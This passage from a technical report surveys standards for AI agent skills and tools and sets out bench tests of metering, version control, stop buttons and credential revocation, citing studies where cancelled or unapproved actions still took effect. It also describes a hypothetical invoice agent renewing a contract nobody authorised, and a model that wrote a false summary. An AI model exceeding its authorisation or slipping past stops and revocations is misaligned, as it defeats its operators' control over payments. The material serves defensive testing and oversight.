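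The standard will focus on agents that serve the public, so an internal purchasing agent would probably fall outside it. Xinhua lists loss of control over permissions and misuse of tools among the risks that prompted the project. The requirements should be specific enough to test, and will give regulators a basis for supervising agents and controlling their access to the market. It is unclear from the announcement whether the requirements will include usage records, version control or a stop function.

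In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, launched a voluntary self-discipline convention for agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), the convention's eight measures call for technology and standards for metering resources, and for systems that cut an agent off when it behaves abnormally. Its supporters also promise to try to ensure that models, plugins and skills come from reliable sources. That promise is hard to test, because a company could install a malicious skill and still claim that it had tried.

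A less prominent document is more useful as a checklist. *Technical requirements for construction of agents* (2026), also known as T/ZGCSC 031-2026, is a standard from an industry alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. It took effect on 13 June 2026, but only for those who adopt it. It requires an agent system to:

- record the complete chain of tool calls and limit the resources each tool can use
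- manage tool versions and check their compatibility
- obtain human confirmation before calling a high-risk tool
- let authorised users pause, take over or forcibly end a task at any time.

The standard covers measurement, change and termination, but only briefly. It sets no deadline for a stop, and "manage versions" could mean anything from keeping a list to enforcing a digest. It also requires interrupted tasks to resume where they left off, but does not require idempotency keys or any other protection against duplicate actions.

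### An individual Internet-Draft on the agent lifecycle

*The requirements of Agent Lifecycle Management* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole life of agents that operate telecommunications networks. All four authors work for China Telecom. Like the draft on usage accounting by Zhang and colleagues, it is an individual Internet-Draft. Its header lists "Standards Track" only as the status the authors intend, and the draft is not binding. The version of 19 July 2026 expires on 20 January 2027.

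At registration, the operator records the agent's identifier, source, role, location and status, the entity accountable for it, and how it relates to devices, services and other agents. For deployment, the draft treats the model, prompts, knowledge, tools, workflows and settings as one configuration, much like Quessadda-Vial's release baseline.

Once the agent is running, the operator tracks tool versions, the state of their interfaces and the dependencies between skills. It measures model calls, tokens, response times, success rates and costs. For each change, it records a description, the scope of its impact, the evaluation results and the release status.

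To retire an agent, the operator cancels its identity, revokes its permissions, disconnects its tools, clears its knowledge and memory, ends its links with other agents and archives its operational data. The draft gives no order for these steps, so an operator could follow it and still clear the memory before archiving the evidence in it. Sun and colleagues do not explain how to cancel a tool call that has already begun.

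The draft is also closer to a list of needs than to a specification. Sun and colleagues repeatedly write that the IETF "may need to" define a mechanism. Under the draft's conventions, words such as "must" have their formal meaning only in capitals, and the requirements are in lower case.

### ITU-T, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The International Telecommunication Union's standards arm, ITU-T, issues Recommendations that are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. ITU's *AI Agents* lists F.748.46, on how to evaluate agents in areas such as perception, memory and planning, alongside work on interoperability and collaboration. The item closest to skill control is F.AIAP, a framework for agent platforms that includes managing tool components. The summaries do not mention usage records, pinning or cancellation.

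The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary for private companies. It includes monitoring third-party resources, managing changes, deactivating systems that do not perform as intended and decommissioning them safely. A company could apply each of these practices to skills, but the framework sets no deadlines or measures for them.

NIST has also proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. Its August 2025 concept paper included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but set no requirements. SP 800-53 already covers configuration changes, external services and audit records, so an agent overlay would be most useful if it explained how to apply those controls to a tool that the model selects by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*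 (2026) refers to two newer pieces of NIST's work, an AI Agent Standards Initiative and an analysis of public comments on agent security. The analysis summarises opinions and sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. It is voluntary, but an organisation can obtain certification, and a customer can demand certification in a contract. The standard sets requirements for planned changes and for relevant services from outside suppliers, and its annex includes controls for event logs, monitoring and suppliers. An organisation can leave out an annex control if it justifies the omission.

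The purchasing company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to justify assessing the payment provider and reviewing version 1.5 of the package, but the standard does not require it to pin a digest or stop a call within ten seconds. A certificate would show that the company has a process for managing AI, but not that its stop button works. ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with control more directly, but it also covers AI systems in general.

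### Are general rules enough?

There is a reasonable case against special rules for skills. A skill is software or a service from a supplier, and most large companies already have procedures for approving changes, assessing suppliers and revoking access. Article 26 of the AI Act takes this approach with banks and other regulated financial institutions, treating their duty to monitor a high-risk system as fulfilled if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law. The law firm Steptoe describes agents in the EU as already subject to several overlapping laws, so another set could add paperwork without improving control.

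One argument against relying on change and supplier reviews is that they assume a person decides in advance which software to use and what to use it for. An agent makes part of that decision while it is working. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a new contract. Neither review would catch the problem, because no software version has changed and the supplier is already approved.

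The example is hypothetical and comes from OpenAI, which sells agents, so it does not show how often such cases occur. It does show that an action can be unapproved even when every component is approved. Sun and colleagues add that an agent can handle the same task differently after a change in its model, knowledge or surroundings, which limits the value of a single acceptance test. OpenAI describes the underlying concepts as familiar and says the older frameworks are being extended for agents.

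General rules work better when the agent has less freedom to choose its skills. If the purchasing agent can use only ten skills, each pinned to an approved digest, ordinary change management covers the packages and supplier rules cover the services behind them. If it can search the web for new skills, nobody can review them in advance. Even with ten approved skills, the agent could use the payment tool for the wrong purpose, so the company also needs a limit tied to the task, such as a gateway rule that refuses any payment without a valid purchase order. That rule would have stopped the subscription renewal. A company could introduce such a rule under its existing procedures, but none of the general standards specifically requires it.

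### Coverage of the three controls

"Partly" in the table means that a document covers only some cases or leaves the details to the organisation.

| Document | Force and status | Whom it binds | Measurement | Change | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes: monitoring and logs | Partly: agreements with suppliers | Yes: interruption and suspension of the whole system |
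| EU Data Act | Law; has applied since 12 September 2025 | Providers of data processing services | No | No | Partly: switching, data export and erasure |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | National guidance | Nobody directly | Not in the ministry's account | Partly: updates to capability descriptions | Partly: suspension and revocation of identities |
| China's planned mandatory standard | Project approved in July 2026 | Nobody yet; would cover agents that serve the public | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
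| Chinese industry convention | Voluntary; launched in November 2026 | Its supporters, by their own promise | Partly: development of metering | Partly: reliable sources for skills | Partly: cutting off abnormal behaviour |
| T/ZGCSC 031-2026 | Voluntary; in effect since 13 June 2026 | Organisations that adopt it | Yes: records of tool calls | Yes: version management | Yes: pausing and ending tasks |
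| Sun and colleagues | Individual Internet-Draft; expires on 20 January 2027 | Nobody | Yes: calls, tokens and costs | Yes: versions and dependencies | Partly: retirement, but not calls in progress |
| ITU-T's work on agents | Voluntary Recommendations and work in progress | Nobody, unless national law adopts it | Not in the summaries | Partly: management of tool components | Not in the summaries |
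| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; published in 2023 | Organisations that adopt it | Partly: monitoring | Partly: change management | Partly: deactivation and decommissioning |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary and certifiable; published in 2023 | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it by contract | Partly: event logs | Partly: planned changes and supplier controls | No specific control |

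## How can the controls be tested?

Pressing the stop button during a real payment run would show whether it works, but a failure would cost real money. It is safer to start on a test bench, a copy of the system that cannot reach a bank. The purchasing company's bench would combine its real runtime, gateway and payment package with a test registry and a simulated payment provider. (The bench and its figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

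The simulated provider answers calls as the real one would and records every payment in its own ledger, which has to be separate from the software under test. Testers then compare this ledger with the runtime's and the gateway's logs. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) used this arrangement to test an agent runtime against ten kinds of fault, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems.

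Many of the tests don't need a live model. Xu captured 96 model responses and replayed them, so every version of the runtime received the same requests. For tests with a live model, the company can put a proxy between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MCP-Injector, which delays, drops or alters MCP responses on a schedule generated from a fixed random seed and logs every fault it introduces.

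That log is important. In Xu's original experiment, 500 trials on each system were supposed to lose or delay the target's reply, but no record confirmed that this had happened. Xu had to classify those results as unknown and run a supplementary experiment.

Testers should also run each test with the control switched off, because a test that passes either way doesn't show whether the control works. When Xu disabled the authorisation check, all 100 unauthorised actions went through, and with the check on, none did.

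### Six faults to introduce

The time limits in this table come from the company's own requirements.

| Fault | What the testers do | Expected result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate request | Drop the provider's reply so that the runtime sends the payment again | The ledger shows one payment, and the company establishes that it settled | Second payments; outcomes still unknown |
| Lost cancellation message | Press stop during a batch and discard the cancellation requests | The gateway refuses new payments, and the company records those in progress as settled | Stopping time at the median and 99th percentile; surviving processes |
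| Changed response, same version | Make the provider deduct a 5-euro fee from each payment without changing its version number | The next scheduled check raises an alarm, and the gateway suspends the tool | Payments between the change and the alarm |
| Stale cache | Withdraw approval of version 1.4 just after the gateway has stored it | The gateway refuses version 1.4 within 15 minutes | Calls on the unapproved version, in total and after 15 minutes |
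| Unreachable registry | Disconnect the registry for 10 minutes, then for 30 | Payments continue until the stored approval is 15 minutes old, then stop until the registry returns | Calls without a valid approval; legitimate payments refused |
| Call that bypasses the gateway | Run a script that connects directly to the provider, before and after revoking its credential | The network blocks the script; with that block off, reconciliation finds the payment | Missing records; calls after revocation |

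### Duplicates and unknown outcomes

Xu's full runtime recorded each action before attempting it, sent the target an idempotency key, and queried the target after a crash. It caused no repeated effects in 200 crash and replay trials, while each of three simpler versions caused them in 117 trials.

Xu then switched off only the query that runs after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the runtime crashed just after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A company that counted only duplicate payments would pass this version, and its accounts staff would have to investigate every crash by hand. The bench therefore has to count unknown outcomes as well.

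The choice of test actions also affects the result. In the supplementary experiment on lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 trials all used an action that changed a case's state, and the target rejected the second attempt because the state had already changed. Payments lack this natural protection. The payment tests should also include two genuine invoices from the same supplier for the same amount, because suppressing the second as a duplicate would also be an error.

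These protections slowed the runtime to about a seventh of the speed of the least protected version. Even at its slowest average of 3 operations a second, it could still handle the purchasing agent's batch, which runs at 2 payments a second. More seriously, when Xu introduced faults in writing the evidence, the full runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark them as complete without that evidence.

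### Effects after a stop

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop functions of six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The test programs were small and contained no model. In every framework, at least one configuration let a tool take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. In three of them, this did not happen when the same tool used purely asynchronous code, which the framework could interrupt. A result for one tool may therefore not apply to another in the same framework, so the company has to test its own payment tool.

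Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested whether an effect that an agent has already scheduled still goes through after someone stops the agent. It did in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one that only retired the agent's authority at its source. It did not in the runs that also installed a block at the point where the effect would take place. The suite had only 17 cases, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate how often it causes trouble.

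Testers should keep watching the ledger after the last local process has ended, because the provider may still be holding a payment. If it can hold one until Friday, testers can move the simulated provider's clock forward to that day and check whether the payment goes through. They should also list the processes still running in the agent's container ten seconds after the stop.

An average stopping time can hide slow stops. Suppose 300 test stops have a median of 3 seconds, but the slowest five take 40 seconds. At two payments a second, 6 more payments go through during a typical stop and 80 during a slow one. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99 per cent of stops finish, would show the slow stops. Testers should press the stop button at different points in a payment, because pressing it at the same safe moment every time would miss them.

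### Changed services and stale approvals

In the changed-response test, the supplier receives 4,795 euros instead of 4,800, but the provider still reports that the payment succeeded. The company's regular test calls can detect this if they pay a known amount into one of the company's own accounts and someone checks how much arrives. The company makes about 43 payments per working day, so the fault could affect up to 43 payments before a daily check detects it, or about 5 before an hourly check does.

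An agent is unlikely to notice a faulty tool response. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed recorded tool responses with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result. For the weakest agent, retrying after timeouts raised the success rate from as little as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. When data was out of date, the same agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10 whatever the remedy, presumably because asking again produces the same wrong answer.

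*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a similar test, which replaces a correct result with a plausible wrong one in a valid format. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes changes in a response's structure, which it attributes to mismatched interface versions. Both test how an agent copes with a bad response, but not how long an organisation takes to discover that a service has changed without a new version number. There seems to be little published evidence on that delay, so the company will have to measure it on its own test bench.

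Iannillo and colleagues offer some guidance on which faults to include in a test. They classified 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects and based their experiment's mix of faults on the failures reported there. About 71 per cent of the mix was explicit errors and 19 per cent was wrong or malformed content. People are more likely to report persistent faults, so these shares do not show how often each fault occurs in operation. In 450 runs with this mix, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

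To find the longest delay the stale cache can cause, testers should withdraw the approval immediately after the gateway stores it. Withdrawing it at random moments would give an average delay of about seven and a half minutes and could miss the worst case. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) shows the same pattern on a shorter scale. It checked for revocations every 5 seconds and took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting requests.

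In a simulated outage of the revocation service, the same prototype rejected all 1,000 test requests once its stored information had expired. However, the AWS credentials it issued lasted at least 900 seconds. The prototype restricted their use, but a revocation test that measured only the broker's refusals would miss credentials already issued.

The outage test also has to count legitimate payments that the gateway refuses. Otherwise, a gateway that refused everything would get a perfect score.

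### Calls after revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested revocation on 16 cloud servers. Eight gateways controlled access to files and a database. Two intermediate servers received revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one intermediate server and its gateways and left everything else working.

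The affected server acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer's records showed successful delivery, but the server's four gateways did not receive it. They allowed 112 of the 225 test calls, and all 112 took effect. Without the fault, no calls got through, and once the experimenters repaired the connection, the gateways again refused every call.

The 112 calls were all the calls assigned to the four isolated gateways, so the experiment does not show how often revocation fails. It is useful because it separates delivery of a revocation from its enforcement. The company should therefore use the provider's ledger to find the last payment that went through.

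Liu, Yu and Zhang also ran a live agent on ten tasks, twice under each condition. With normal revocation, it made 31 further calls and the gateways denied them all. With the fault, it made 344 calls, which changed files or database records 145 times. An agent that keeps succeeding has more reason to continue, so the totals are not a fair comparison of rates, but they suggest measuring revocation delay in calls as well as seconds. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a 60-second delay could allow about 6,000 unauthorised calls at 100 calls per time step. The purchasing agent would make 120 payments from its batch in that minute.

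The bypass test needs two runs. In the first, the network block is on and nothing should reach the ledger. In the second, the block is off so that testers can check whether the company's reconciliation works, which the first run can't show. The payment should go through and then appear as unexplained when the company reconciles its records the next morning.

### What zero failures prove

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

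(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, meaning that a clean run of 300 would be unlikely if the rate were higher. At a rate just under the bound, the control would still fail on about nine of the company's 940 monthly payments, so 300 trials may be far too few for a control that protects large sums.

If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. If the company then fixes the fault and repeats only that trial, it can't claim 300 clean results, because the other 299 tested the old software. The count starts again after any fix that could affect the result.

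The same calculation applies to stopping times. If 299 independent stops all finish within ten seconds, the company can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of stops would finish within that time, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. With only 20 stops, the reported 99th percentile is essentially just the slowest time observed.

Some controls need only a few trials. A gateway rule that refuses payments above 5,000 euros should give the same result every time, so a few test payments around the limit are more useful than 300 of 6,000 euros. Large samples are necessary where timing, network conditions or a model's choices can change the result.

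### Repeated runs of one scenario

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one scenario may be related, just as payments within one session are.

A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how strongly the results within a scenario resemble each other, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Suppose the company runs 10 scenarios 30 times each. If ρ is 0, it has 300 effective trials and a bound of 1 per cent. If ρ is 0.1, it has about 77 and a bound of about 4 per cent. If ρ is 1, it has only 10, and the bound is 26 per cent. A test with no failures provides no information about ρ, so adding scenarios is usually better than adding repetitions.

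Treating repeated trials as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. Xu's experiment ran thousands of trials, but they came from only 24 constructed cases. Xu compared the full runtime with the simplest version on lost and delayed replies. If every trial were independent, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Counted by case, the full runtime did better in 8 of the 12 cases compared and tied in the other 4, which gives a probability of about 0.008. Xu offers this second figure only as an illustration, since even the cases may not be independent. The result is still reasonable evidence, but much weaker than it appears when every trial is treated as independent. Liu, Yu and Zhang got exactly 112 effects in all 60 repetitions, and they decline to treat the repetitions as 60 random samples.

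Varying the scenario can also reveal the cause of a failure. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one step that required human approval. All 577 effects scheduled for the same step as the approval request went ahead while the workflow was supposedly paused. None of the 694 effects scheduled for later steps did. Running a single workflow 1,000 times would have produced a failure either every time or never, depending on the workflow.

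### The July 2026 security benchmark

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test of agent security. It is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, and expires on 6 January 2027. All four authors work for China Mobile. The test has 55 metrics in four groups: 10 for the model, 14 for interaction, 9 for operation and 22 for basic security.

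Each metric is the share of tests passed, and late responses count as failures. This suits a stop button, which has to work in time. However, the draft sets no deadline, so two evaluators could give the same button different scores.

Two of the draft's metrics apply directly to skills. The emergency shutdown metric covers remote shutdown commands, stops by users and processes that keep running afterwards. It does not mention work that an outside provider has already accepted. For the plugin and skill security metric, the evaluator uploads a malicious plugin and checks whether the agent blocks its installation or its behaviour. No metric covers usage metering. The draft includes a test of whether logs contain details such as session identifiers and timestamps, but a log could omit 30 payments and still pass.

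To calculate the score, the evaluator multiplies each pass rate by 100, takes a weighted average within each group, and then takes a weighted average of the four groups. Suppose an agent fails every emergency shutdown test and passes everything else. With equal weights,

operational security = (8 × 100 + 0) / 9 ≈ 88.9

overall score = (100 + 100 + 88.9 + 100) / 4 ≈ 97.2

A score of 80 or more means low risk, 60 to 80 means medium risk, and below 60 means high risk. An agent that nobody can shut down would therefore fall well within the low-risk range. It could fail seven of the nine operational metrics completely and still score 80.6.

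To guard against this, the draft bars any agent with a high- or medium-risk defect from receiving the low-risk rating, whatever its score. It also requires the operator to take an agent with a high-risk defect offline immediately. The rating of the unstoppable agent therefore depends on how someone classifies its broken shutdown function, but Han and colleagues neither define the severity levels nor name who assigns them. A vendor that evaluates its own product has an incentive to call the defect minor.

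Taken literally, the rules also assign none of the three levels to an agent with a score of 97 and a high-risk defect, because the high-risk level requires a score below 60. The sensible reading is that the defect overrides the score. A company that uses the benchmark should settle this before testing and have someone other than the vendor classify defects. For the purchasing agent, any failure to block new payments after a stop should count as high-risk.

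Evaluators can also change the total score by choosing different weights. Han and colleagues tested the agent platform Hermes, which scored 28.57 for the model, 7.41 for interaction, 96.67 for operation and 91.67 for basic security. With the weights they chose, the total was 57.3, in the high-risk range. With weights of 10, 10, 40 and 40 per cent, the same results would give 78.9, near the top of the medium-risk range. Chen's slides, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, list comparisons between models among the benchmark's goals, but such comparisons are fair only if the tests and weights are the same.

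Hermes scored 66.7 for emergency shutdown, which would be consistent with passing two of three tests, but the draft does not say how many there were. OpenClaw, the assistant in the inbox incident, failed the plugin test because a malicious skill installed by the evaluators ran its script without a source check or isolation. OpenClaw's overall score of 15.53 appears to be wrong, because the calculation gives the model metrics group 25 points although both listed metrics are 0. Scoring that group 0 would make the total about 9.8. The individual results are more useful than the total for an organisation choosing an agent.

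### Drills in live systems

With a drill in the live system, the company can check whether the employee on call has the stop control on their phone and whether the real provider behaves like the simulated one, which bench tests cannot show. For example, it could run 20 payments of one cent each to another account it owns, have the agent make a deliberate mistake, and time how long the employee takes to notice and stop it. Unlike the bench tests of the stop button, this measures how long the employee takes to detect the mistake and decide to act.

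The agent's test payments should use a separate credential, because revoking the normal one would interrupt real payments. To test revocation, the company revokes the test credential, keeps sending one-cent payments by every route, and records the last one the provider accepts. The provider should agree to the test in advance, and someone who isn't taking part should be ready to end it if it affects other work.

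The company can safely block its own gateway's connection to the registry for a few minutes. Tests with malicious plugins belong in a test environment, and Han and colleagues require physical isolation between the evaluation and production environments. They also recommend monthly or quarterly inspections for agents rated low-risk, which seems a reasonable interval for drills too. The company should run an extra drill after replacing the gateway or changing the on-call arrangements.

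Four successful drills a year are too few to show that the failure rate is low, since the 95 per cent upper bound is still about 53 per cent. The drills are meant to find broken assumptions, such as an expired login or a button still connected to the old gateway. Organisations can announce the first drill but should run later ones without warning during an agreed week, because a team that is waiting for an alarm will respond unusually fast.

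### Retesting after a model change

A gateway should enforce the same rules whichever model the agent uses, but a new model may send different combinations of calls. Khan measured how often models requested an action that needed approval and another call in the same turn. This matters because the other call can still run while the frameworks pause for approval.

GPT-4o produced the combination in 14 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. DeepSeek V4-flash never did in 975 runs. The risky tasks also differed between models. GPT-4o produced the combination in 75 per cent of runs on a clean-up task but never on a transfer task, where Claude's rate was 34 per cent. In a separate experiment with live models and unmodified frameworks, an effect occurred despite the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at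 a time, so the problem may be much rarer in ordinary use.

A control may pass a test with one model only because that model never triggered the fault. The test bench should therefore include a scripted version of the dangerous combination, which tests the control regardless of what the current model tends to do. After changing models, the company can repeat the scripted tests quickly and spend most of its effort on tests with the live model.

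Retesting is still needed with a larger model. Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of the open model gpt-oss under the same mix of faults. The larger completed 91.1 per cent of its runs and the smaller 95.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model mattered more in Han and colleagues' test of OpenClaw, where a commercial Qwen model recognised that a link to a paper was wrong and stopped, while a smaller local one downloaded the file and wrote a false summary.

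The comparison is fairest when both models are given the same invoices and the same schedule of faults. This is difficult because the new model may make a call that the old one never made, so there is no recorded response for it. AgentCheck replays recorded responses while the calls match, then sends later calls to the live tools. On the payment bench, those later calls should go to the simulated provider instead.

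*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends revoking an agent's access when certain events occur, including a change of model or prompt. The organisation would therefore suspend the purchasing agent's permission to pay before the change and restore it only after the new model had passed the tests. Employees would have to make any urgent payments themselves in the meantime.
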